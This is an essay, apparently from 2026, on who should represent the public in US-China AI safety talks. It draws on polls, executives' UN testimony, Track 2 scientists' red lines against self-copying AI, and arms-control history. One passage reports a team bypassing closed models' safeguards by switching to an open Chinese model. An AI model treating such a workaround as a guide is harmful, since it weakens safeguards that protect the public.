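Americans care about the race with China, though less than their politicians' speeches suggest. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead. The gap between age groups was wider, at 56% of people aged 65 and over against 26% of those under 30. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September, most people wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports a survey by the polling company Change Research that made voters choose between the two aims.

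| Poll | Question, in summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 adults | How important is it for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very, 34% somewhat, 22% not too or not at all |
| AP-NORC in Los Angeles Times, October 2026 | How important is it for the government to compete with countries such as China on AI? | Just under half extremely or very |
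| Quinnipiac in Sada El-Balad, September 2026 | Should safety take priority over staying ahead? | 81% yes |
| Change Research in Swartz, 3–7 April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China might take the lead? | A majority for stricter rules |

Most people put safety first when polls make them choose, but the questions assume that only the United States would hold back. If both countries accepted the same limit, Americans could have more safety without giving up their position, so the polls may understate support for a US-China agreement. They could also overstate it, because people who like the idea of a shared limit may doubt that China would keep to it.

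No published poll appears to have asked Americans about the Dialogue. The nearest evidence is the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), which surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025. It found that 74% wanted their government to seek an international treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Support had been 81% a year earlier, according to CISSM (2025), the University of Maryland centre that ran the survey. Such a treaty would go much further than the human-control pledge of November 2026.

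Americans' general attitudes to China leave room for talks. Kafura (2026) reports in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* that more than half of Americans favour cooperation and engagement with China, and that the number of Republicans who do so is growing. Support for engagement coexists with negative views of China. Just after the Shenzhen summit, 28% of Americans called it an enemy and 32% unfriendly, according to YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026). The parties differ on the purpose of cooperation. In a survey reported by EconoTimes in *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds*, most Democrats considered cooperation on problems such as arms control very important, whereas Republicans wanted the United States to remain the stronger power. Trump could probably win his own voters'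 support for an agreement more easily if he presented it as protecting an American lead.

### How firm are these opinions?

Small changes in wording can greatly change poll results on AI risk, so people can pick figures that make the public look terrified or calm. In the autumn of 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned AI could threaten human survival, and 63% told Politico that there was a real possibility of AI destroying humanity. But The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that only 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction in an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll. All three figures can be right, since a person can worry about a danger and still think it unlikely.

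Support for a ban on local data centres can also depend on the alternative offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026 by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more caution on AI. The ban won 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, but voters preferred required safeguards whenever the institute offered them. Some people who tell pollsters they support a ban may therefore be objecting to the lack of rules.

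Campaign groups sometimes write questions that suggest the answer. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways and gave examples, including nuclear weapons and blackmail, before people answered. 63% said yes. More hopeful wording has the opposite effect. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) asked about the use of AI in science and technology, and 45% agreed that it would make life better for the average person, while 35% agreed that it would make it worse. When Quinnipiac asked about people's own daily lives, 53% expected more harm than good.

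To try to get more considered answers, the Maryland researchers gave people background information and arguments from both sides, which experts on each side had checked. Their questionnaire, Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), shows how persuadable the respondents were. On a plan for government safety tests, 83% found the first argument in favour convincing, but 60% also found the first argument against it convincing. At the end, 79% supported the plan. Support expressed after hearing the opposing case is better evidence of what people want than a quick answer, although the respondents came from online panels that people choose to join.

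Many people also know little about the subject. In that survey, 31% had heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI. Pew found that a third of adults weren't sure whether the United States or China was ahead. Those who chose one of the two picked China by three to one, contrary to Trump's ranking. So a voter may support American restraint while believing the United States has already lost its lead.

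Data centres came to matter to voters in the 2026 midterm elections because people could see them, hear them and worry about their electricity bills. Many Republican candidates distanced themselves from the White House's AI policy before the vote, according to 聯合新聞網's *美67％民眾不認同川普放任AI發展*. A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents has no such local effects, so politicians who ignore public opinion on the talks will probably lose few votes unless an accident brings the subject into the news.

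### What is known about Chinese opinion?

Surveys suggest that people in China are much more optimistic about AI than Americans are. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos found that 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. However, Ipsos warns that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. The question was also about products, and a person can enjoy using a chatbot while fearing that a more powerful system could escape human control.

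Fear of the authorities makes political answers harder to interpret. The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested this with list experiments published in 2024. In these experiments, participants say how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Some lists include an extra, sensitive statement, and the difference between the average counts shows what share of people agree with it. When asked directly, more than 90% of Chinese respondents expressed support for the Communist Party, but the list experiments put support at only 50% to 70%.

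Chinese survey respondents can discuss AI more safely than they can discuss the Party. But Xi has publicly said that humans must control AI, so agreeing with that is safer than complaining that the government is moving too fast or has conceded too much to Washington. Censorship also affects what respondents know. If officials suppressed news of an AI accident, a survey could find little concern because few respondents had heard of it.

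Foreign researchers can still ask people in China some questions about foreign policy. In 2025 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center found that 41% of Chinese people thought their country wanted a dominant role in the world, compared with 78% of Americans (Chicago Council on Global Affairs, *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations*). Researchers could use a similar survey to ask both publics whether they would accept the same limit on AI, which would be more useful than another comparison of how optimistic they are about AI.

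### Elected politicians

American politicians have the best claim to represent the public, since voters chose them and can remove them. But voters also weigh prices, immigration and other issues, so a vote for Trump or for a Democratic senator is weak evidence of what the voter thinks about frontier models. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and about four in ten trusted neither party on AI. Only about half of those who identified with a party thought their own side would handle it better.

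Trump's critics don't fully match public opinion either. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill in September to ban it. They have a good deal of support, but more people in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to slow down than to stop.

Politicians also need money for campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour lighter regulation. Anthropic has funded campaigning on the other side. Most legislators depend on others for technical knowledge, and companies can afford to supply a lot of it.

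Trump announced joint guardrails less than three weeks after the midterms, so voters may have had some effect, though Xi faced no election. The announcement also came during a series of technology failures that led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, as KJZZ reported.

### Company heads

On 23 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the UN Security Council for shared international rules. Amodei wanted countries to start with something they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and then a global alert system. Altman called for fast, shared incident reporting. He also said that OpenAI had slowed its own work before and would do so again. Roytburg pointed out that this weakens the industry's usual argument that no company can leave the race.

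Boards and investors chose both men. They know more about frontier models than almost any diplomat, but their companies sell closed models. Only a few well-funded companies could easily afford the testing and verification they propose, so such rules could protect their companies from smaller competitors as well as protect the public from accidents. A company that slows down alone loses business to its rivals, so slowing down alone is better evidence of sincere concern than asking for a slowdown that binds everybody.

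Other executives disagreed. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the council that his team had tried to use closed American models against the July attack, but the models' safeguards blocked it, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. He was more worried about a few companies and countries controlling AI than about powerful AI itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta indicated in an interview with NBC News that he saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown. Both positions suit the executives' businesses, since Hugging Face distributes open models and Meta is trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. They may still be right, but a government that consults only Amodei and Altman will hear one commercial view of safety.

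The public doesn't regard any of them as its representative. In the Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% didn't have much, and 3% had a lot. Gallup found that only 16% of Americans would let each company write its own rules and 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests.

### Employees

Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", an appeal about the speed of AI development, have a different kind of authority because they can see experiments and failed safeguards that their employers may not report. Many also own shares in their companies and could lose money in a slowdown, which makes their warnings more credible. But an employee may also gain a reputation from a warning or want to hold back a competitor.

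Nobody elected the signatories, and they can't speak even for colleagues who refused to sign. Engineers are also richer, younger and more interested in technology than most of the people whose jobs AI might affect. Negotiators should treat the signatories as witnesses who can tell Bessent that a safety test doesn't work, but who have no special right to decide how much risk other people should run.

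To warn about AI risks, employees need protection more than a seat in the talks. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits large AI developers from punishing staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. A Chinese engineer who publicly accused a national champion of recklessness would take a greater personal risk, so warnings from inside companies will mostly concern American ones.

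### Scientists in Track 2 talks

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought Chinese and Western scientists together since 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton from Canada, Stuart Russell from the United States, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several "red lines" for AI systems, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and that none should help design weapons of mass destruction. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, they called for independent verification and for developers to show that their systems would stay under human control.

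These statements are more specific than anything Trump and Xi have published. They show that experts from both countries can agree on a text, but the experts had an easier job than the governments do, because they didn't have to decide who would inspect a Chinese data centre or what would happen to a company that crossed a line. Brookings and Tsinghua CISS have run a separate series of talks since 2019, which has included work on a shared glossary. The presidents' trouble with the words "superintelligence" and "guardrails" suggests that a glossary is needed.

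The organisers of such meetings naturally invite people who already take the risks seriously, so researchers who think the danger is exaggerated are less likely to attend. Scientists may also gain funding and influence if governments spend more on safety. Chinese participants often work for state universities and may need permission to travel, which limits what they can say but makes their government more likely to hear about the discussion.

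The public seems willing to give scientists a larger part in decisions about AI. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, American adults preferred to have international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies, rather than technology companies, determine how advanced AI develops. But while scientists can estimate how likely an accident is, they have no special expertise in whether faster medical discovery is worth that risk.

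### Unions and campaign groups

Unions have members who pay dues and, in the United States, elect their leaders. They also know how employers use AI at work. But only about a tenth of American employees belong to one, and a union has a duty to protect its members' jobs even when consumers or unemployed people would benefit from automation. In China the only legal national union organisation is the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party controls, so workers there have no independent body that could ask He Lifeng to put employment on the agenda.

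Campaign groups can be quicker and more specific. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Tens of thousands of people signed within days. But people choose whether to sign a petition, so signatories may not represent the wider public, and the group's donors and directors decide what the group says.

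These groups commission many of the polls they cite as proof of public support. Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe. The figure in the Politico poll a year later was much lower, at 48%, but the questions differed, so the comparison is rough. Campaigners and independent pollsters agree on the broader claim that Americans want more caution.

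### People in other countries

Nearly four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. Their governments can follow or influence AI policy through two new bodies. One is an international scientific panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess evidence for all member states. Bengio, its co-chair, told the Security Council that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". The panel can inform a small country about the risks, but it can't negotiate with Washington or Beijing for that country.

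China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It promises developing countries a share in AI, so that a few American companies don't dominate the technology. China could also benefit, because members may adopt Chinese models and support its campaign against American chip controls. Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. That position leaves China with less competition for these countries' support.

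Pakistan, a founding member of the new organisation, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology", though its foreign minister also wanted people to keep control of AI. The worry is that rich countries will build advanced AI first and then call it too dangerous for others to have. In a Pew survey, 51% of Americans also expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, while 7% expected it to narrow the gap.

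The objection is a strong one against chip controls and a ban on releasing open-weight models. But poorer countries have fewer specialists to repair the damage if someone uses such a model for a cyberattack. The objection hardly applies to the incident channel, which takes nothing away from anyone. Third countries would benefit from receiving its notices, and Australia's experience with OpenAI shows that even a rich ally can't count on being told promptly about an incident.

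### Could citizens take part directly?

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen by lottery to resemble the population, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Members don't have to raise money or win re-election, and they have time to learn about issues that a poll respondent may never have considered. Organisers have tried several versions of this format to discuss AI.

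| Year | Organiser | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 Americans, online | Principles for a chatbot, about half of them overlapping with Anthropic's own |
| 2023 | Meta and Stanford University | About 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Support for human-like chatbots if users know they are talking to AI |
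| 2023 | Connected by Data, a British campaign group | About a dozen people in the United Kingdom | A call for a global AI body that includes citizens, experts and developing countries |
| 2024 | Belgian government | 60 residents of Belgium | Recommendations for EU policy on AI |

Anthropic trained a model on the public's principles and found that it was less biased than a comparison model and about as capable. This is the clearest case of public views changing an AI system, though it was an experiment and participants only suggested short statements and voted on them. Meta's forum involved longer discussion, but the company chose a subject that didn't threaten its business. None of the four groups had to decide what to offer China, and none could make a government follow its advice.

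An assembly on the US-China talks would need people from both countries. Local officials in China have tried something similar. In 2005 officials in Zeguo, a township in eastern China, let about 270 randomly selected residents discuss 30 possible building projects, then funded the ones the residents ranked highest. But the local authorities approved the agenda, and roads and sewage plants are less politically risky to discuss than Xi's foreign policy. Americans could reasonably doubt whether Chinese members were free to disagree, and both sides could argue for months over who wrote the briefing papers.

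Putting public-interest advisers on the delegations would be simpler. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, requires each country to send two government delegates, one workers' delegate and one employers' delegate, each with their own vote. Advisers to Bessent and He would not need a vote. With security clearance, they could read the drafts and object in writing if a negotiator traded a testing rule for soybean purchases, and Congress could see the objection later. But advisers chosen by Bessent would have little reason to object. An independent body would have to appoint them for fixed terms, which Congress could arrange in the United States. Beijing would probably appoint people it trusted, as it does for its workers' seat at the ILO.

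## Who took part in past arms control talks, and did it matter?

Including outsiders in arms control talks has improved some agreements, usually because the outsiders knew something the negotiators didn't or could help win approval at home. Outsiders have seldom persuaded a major power to give up a weapon its leaders wanted. Governments have also tended to invite outsiders when they already wanted an agreement, so it is hard to tell how much the outsiders contributed.

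### Fallout and the Limited Test Ban

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best-known case in which people harmed by a weapon influenced an agreement about it. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric nuclear tests by the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 8. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to one man's death. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that atmospheric tests damaged health, although its own studies had raised questions about radioactive strontium-90 in food.

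Strontium-90 falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in children's bones and teeth because it behaves like calcium in the body. In 1958 scientists and other citizens in St Louis, Missouri, began asking families for baby teeth so they could measure it. Volunteers handed out forms through schools, churches and scout groups, and collected almost 15,000 teeth in the first year and almost 300,000 by 1970, according to the Becker Medical Library. The government's Public Health Service paid for the laboratory, as the Missouri Encyclopedia notes, although the research embarrassed another federal agency.

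Louise Reiss, the doctor who directed the survey, published early results in the journal *Science* in 1961. President John F. Kennedy telephoned her at home afterwards, according to The Week's *Louise Reiss, 1920–2011*. Her husband Eric, also a doctor, presented the findings to the Senate in support of the treaty. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that an average St Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. That figure can't have influenced the treaty, because children born in 1963 didn't start losing their baby teeth until about 1969. The senators had earlier results, which showed a smaller rise.

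Kennedy was already seeking a test ban before he heard about the teeth. Burr and Montford say his main motive was to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, particularly to China. He feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was worried about a nuclear-armed West Germany. Before them, President Dwight Eisenhower had wanted to improve his country's image. He complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

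The campaigners probably had more influence on the treaty's approval than on the decision to negotiate. When Kennedy announced the agreement in July 1963, he spoke of children "with cancer in their bones", according to PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage*. Burr and Montford attribute the treaty's wide public support to years of anti-nuclear campaigning and the White House's own efforts. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than the required two-thirds, so the campaign was decisive only if it won over at least 15 senators.

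### Why testing continued underground

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. The United States believed that instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so it wanted to inspect some suspicious sites each year. The Soviet Union said that each country's own instruments were enough. The declassified American history in *Comprehensive Test Ban* (LBJ Library, 2025) gives this dispute as the reason a complete ban was impossible that year.

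The two sides came close on the number of inspections. The United States first wanted about 20 a year, later 8 to 10, and Kennedy would have considered 5 or 6. Khrushchev suggested 2 or 3. But they also disagreed about how inspectors would work, and Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. More skilful negotiators could have compromised between three and five, but they would have had more trouble winning over a leader who wanted to hide his country's weakness.

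Part of the dispute did come from leaving people out. After a series of underground tests in 1958, a US Air Force office concluded that detecting such tests would be much harder than an international conference of experts had estimated that summer. The office had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Soviet scientists challenged the figures, and even some Air Force scientists doubted them, but the work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years. Independent seismologists might have found it in months. Before the error was discovered, the United States presented the data at the talks in Geneva, where the Soviet delegation dismissed it as a diversion.

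The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued in April 1963 that the country needed tests "in all environments" to keep its superiority in nuclear weapons. Their opposition could have led the Senate to reject the treaty. They accepted it after the White House agreed to their conditions on continued testing and better monitoring. With that leverage, they got more from the final bargain than the families who had sent in teeth.

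The families got what mattered most to them, as strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half in about four years, according to PeaceVoice. But the treaty also removed the most visible reason to object to testing, and the United States carried out roughly twice as many tests after 1963 as before. China and France refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere, so the treaty did not protect people living near their test sites.

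### Two delegations at SALT

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, began in Helsinki in November 1969 and produced two agreements in May 1972. One, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against missiles. The other froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The US and Soviet governments sent delegations with much more technical knowledge than the public record shows for the AI talks of 2026.

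| Role or background | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency | Vladimir Semenov, deputy foreign minister |
| Diplomacy | Llewellyn Thompson, later Graham Parsons | Georgy Kornienko |
| Armed forces | General Royal Allison | Generals Nikolai Ogarkov and Nikolai Alekseev |
| Defence ministry or industry | Paul Nitze, former deputy secretary of defense | Pyotr Pleshakov, deputy minister of the radio industry |
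| Science | Harold Brown, president of the California Institute of Technology | Aleksandr Shchukin, member of the Academy of Sciences |

Harold Brown, a member of the American delegation to the SALT talks, held no government post and was "in that sense a public representative", according to *Ambassador Raymond L. Garthoff* (Garthoff 1998), an oral history by the delegation's executive secretary. But Brown had previously run a nuclear weapons laboratory and then the Air Force. Neither the American nor the Soviet delegation included anyone from a trade union, a church or a peace group.

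The Soviet delegation included soldiers and diplomats but didn't give them the same information. At one session the diplomat Semenov confused the large Soviet SS-9 missile with the much smaller American Minuteman, and General Ogarkov corrected him. Ogarkov then asked a senior American to stop talking so specifically about Soviet weapons, since such matters "need not concern our civilian colleagues". In *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1974) found it hardly conceivable that a Soviet general would propose discussing missiles with an American without his own side's knowledge.

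Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington for most of this period, later confirmed that the problem was general. At a conference whose transcript is held by the National Security Archive, he said that Soviet diplomats did not know the names of their own country's weapons and used the American ones. He had once asked whether negotiators could visit a factory or an airfield to see the bombers they were discussing, and was told no. He said the soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers in Geneva worked well as a team, and he blamed the problem on poor communication at home rather than disagreement.

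CNA, an American research organisation, similarly concluded in a 2024 study of Russian arms control policy that the military's influence depends partly on whether it can monopolise information and keep civilians out. A seat at talks on military AI would be of limited use to Chinese or American officials if their own armed forces would not tell them what the systems do. Still, Soviet secrecy didn't prevent the SALT agreements. The negotiators worked largely from American estimates of Soviet forces, which the Soviet side did not dispute enough to stop a deal.

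### The back channel

The American delegation was better informed about weapons but not about its own president's diplomacy. Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, negotiated privately with Dobrynin. *Kissinger Conspired with Soviet Ambassador* (Burr, 2007) shows from published records that the secretary of state, William Rogers, knew little about these negotiations. Kissinger didn't tell Smith everything either, but Smith usually told his fellow delegates about the private messages Kissinger sent him, because he thought a delegation should work as one.

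The private channel did break a deadlock. The administration wanted to link limits on missile defences with limits on offensive missiles, and University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* describes this as a three-year effort. Kissinger and Dobrynin agreed on the link in May 1971, and Smith learned of their deal only shortly before it was announced.

It also caused a mistake. The delegation had insisted that any freeze include missiles on submarines, but Kissinger did not secure this in his talks with Dobrynin. American negotiators then spent much of the following year trying to get those missiles back into the freeze. The final agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 950 submarine missiles and the United States 710. Smith criticised Kissinger's handling of the question in his 1980 memoir, *Doubletalk*, though he had his own reasons to resent being bypassed. The mistake resulted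 from who took part in the talks, because people on the American side knew about the problem and had no chance to point it out.

### Could SALT have limited multiple warheads?

The larger failure concerned MIRVs, missiles that carry several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States had begun testing them in 1968 and the Soviet Union had not. In April 1970 the United States proposed banning both tests and deployment, with inspections on Soviet territory. This would have stopped the Soviet Union from testing a weapon the United States had already tested. The Soviet Union proposed banning production and deployment, without inspections. That would have let it catch up on testing, and nobody outside a factory could have checked whether production had stopped.

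Semenov argued for the production ban at a session on 27 April, according to the National Security Archive's *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT*. An American participant told WGBH, a public broadcaster, that senior Soviet officials later said they thought their government would have accepted a ban on testing. This account is second-hand, and the officials may have overestimated their leaders' flexibility. The US delegation asked for authority to explore the idea, but Kissinger did not give it, so Washington never found out whether Moscow would have agreed.

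The talks failed to stop MIRVs despite pressure for limits from inside and outside government. Two weeks before the talks opened, supporters of disarmament called for a halt to MIRV tests, according to Time's *Arms Control*. Smith's agency wanted a general freeze, which the Wilson Center's *Diverting the Arms Race* calls the "Stop-Where-We-Are" proposal. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging Nixon to seek a freeze on strategic weapons. But the Pentagon wanted MIRVs, and Nixon and Kissinger valued the American lead. Campaigners also had no evidence comparable to the baby teeth, because adding warheads to missiles didn't make people ill.

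The American lead in MIRVs didn't last. In May 1972, American officials preparing to defend the agreements expected critics to say that the Soviets "can catch up to us in MIRV" while the United States could not catch up in numbers of missiles, according to *Special SALT Brief* (1972). The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs the next year, and its large missiles could carry many warheads. Kissinger told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of MIRVs more carefully.

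The failure to limit MIRVs came mostly from interests and partly from who had the authority to decide. Adding another scientist to the delegation would have changed little unless the White House had also changed its instructions. A president who treated the US lead as temporary could have let the existing delegates find out whether the Soviets would accept a test ban.

Critics of the agreements also tried to change who took part. Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat who distrusted the Soviet Union, urged Nixon in June 1972 to replace the delegation. Garthoff describes a "purge" the following January, which removed General Allison and most of the State Department and arms control officials. General Edward Rowny, who took Allison's place, recalled in an oral history from the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that Kissinger had let Jackson name the military's representative in return for his support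 of the ABM Treaty. Rowny later opposed the next agreement, SALT II, which never came to a vote in the Senate. Jackson had widened the range of opinion on the delegation but made agreement harder.

### Industry helped one treaty and hindered another

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans all chemical weapons and lets international inspectors visit private chemical plants. Many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make poison gas, so diplomats needed to know what factories made, in what quantities and for whom. Industry representatives advised them on which chemicals to list and how to protect trade secrets. Governments carried out trial inspections at working plants, and in September 1989 officials and companies from dozens of countries met in Canberra to discuss the draft treaty.

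Chemical companies helped design the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which let a plant cover sensitive equipment or limit where inspectors go if it offers another way to answer their questions. American manufacturers then lobbied for ratification. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, and the industry's main association warned that staying out could cost its members about $600 million a year in exports. The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

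Drug companies responded differently to a similar proposal for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no system for checking compliance, and from 1995 governments negotiated a protocol that would require declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. The American pharmaceutical industry opposed routine visits. It feared that inspectors might learn about valuable microbes or production methods, and that even an unfounded suspicion could damage a company's reputation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its negotiator said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put business secrets and national security at risk.

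Both industries took part, so participation alone can't explain the different results. Chemical companies had a commercial reason to want their treaty, whereas drug companies saw mainly drawbacks in theirs. Biological weapons are also harder to rule out by inspection, because someone can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample using ordinary equipment, while a military stock of nerve gas requires tonnes of material. The US government had biodefence projects it wanted to keep secret, and George W. Bush's administration was generally sceptical of new arms control treaties. It might well have rejected the protocol even if the drug companies had supported it.

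AI laboratories resemble drug companies more closely in this respect. Much of a frontier model's value lies in its parameters and training methods, which someone could steal by copying a file. If negotiators asked the laboratories to design inspections, they would get useful advice on protecting those secrets but would need someone else to judge whether the resulting inspections could find anything. The laboratories also have less to gain than the chemical firms did, unless an agreement disadvantages competitors who stay outside it, as the chemical convention does.

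### The Mine Ban Treaty went ahead without the major powers

In October 1992 six charities and human rights groups started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Its members included people who had treated mine injuries, cleared minefields or lost limbs to mines. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, became one of its best-known speakers. The campaigners knew things a military planner might not, such as how long a mine stays dangerous after a war and what an injury does to a farming family's income.

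The campaign to ban landmines first worked through existing UN talks, where any government could block a decision, and which produced only modest restrictions in May 1996. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a complete ban. The campaign was an official observer at the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, and its representatives could speak in the sessions. The rules also allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no single country could block the treaty.

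The United States asked for an exception to the mine ban for Korea, where it relied on mines to slow a North Korean invasion, and for a delay before some obligations took effect. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew from the talks. In December, 122 countries signed the treaty. The United States, Russia and China stayed out and still have not joined.

The treaty still achieved a good deal. Members have destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. Known casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, partly because of clearance work and the end of some conflicts, before new wars pushed the number up again. Wide participation may also have made the text stricter, since campaigners could criticise any government that proposed an exception.

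A strict landmine treaty was easier to agree on without the countries that most wanted exceptions. The American position on landmines has since changed from one president to the next. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which had earlier accepted the campaign's argument for a ban, gave notice that they would leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A coalition of smaller countries could adopt limits on AI in the same way, and these might protect their own citizens from some uses of the technology. But the coalition could not slow frontier development in the United States or China, which would require an agreement that included both countries.

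### Senators as observers

Between 1974 and 1979, American presidents signed three arms control treaties with the Soviet Union that stalled in the Senate. In January 1985, the Senate's party leaders, Republican Bob Dole and Democrat Robert Byrd, set up the Senate Arms Control Observer Group to involve senators earlier. *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985), from Dole's office, names ten members, five from each party, plus the two leaders. Byrd hoped that senators' informal reactions would reach the negotiators "before final decisions on specific issues are made".

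The observers could join the American delegation in Geneva, question negotiators in private and meet Soviet delegates informally, according to *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*, a history published by the Federation of American Scientists. They also reported back to the Senate. Many senators paid little attention at first. An American official who worked on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that the talks seemed to be "on a slow road to nowhere" until near the end, when congressional interest rose quickly.

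All the original observers voted for the INF Treaty in 1988, and it passed by 93 votes to 5. The START treaty on long-range weapons passed by 93 to 6 in 1992. FAS admits that the group's influence is difficult to demonstrate, because both parties supported arms control in those years. The group's own votes did not decide the outcome, since about 28 senators, more than twice its membership, would have had to change sides to defeat either treaty. Its members may have persuaded others, but President Ronald Reagan's support probably mattered more to sceptical Republicans.

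The group's later record was less favourable. By 2009 it had been renamed the National Security Working Group, and senators used it to follow the talks on New START, another treaty with Russia. Jon Kyl, the leading Republican negotiator, used the meetings to attack the treaty and raise other demands. According to one account quoted by FAS, the group was for him "just a tool to stop the policy". The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with 13 Republicans in favour. Only four of those Republicans belonged to the group, and the treaty would still have passed if all four had voted against it.

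An observer group for the AI talks would let senators learn the technical issues and object before Bessent settled the terms. It would require far less legal change than adding public delegates to the talks. But its members would answer to their voters and parties, and a senator who wanted the talks to fail would get the same access as any other member. The group would also have little to observe if the two presidents kept making their most important promises in private conversation.

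### Scientists between the two sides

Pugwash, a series of private conferences, has brought scientists from rival countries together since 1957. During the 1960s, American participants tried to convince Soviet colleagues that missile defences would prompt the other side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders did not accept this at first, and their prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the same argument from the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, in 1967. Five years later, the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

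The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), gives the scientists part of the credit. He argues that Soviet insiders were hard to reach, but that policy could change quickly once an idea got to the leadership. The same may be true of Xi's China. However, in 1969 Congress narrowly agreed to fund an American missile defence system, and Soviet leaders may have signed the treaty to stop a system they feared, regardless of their scientists' views on stability.

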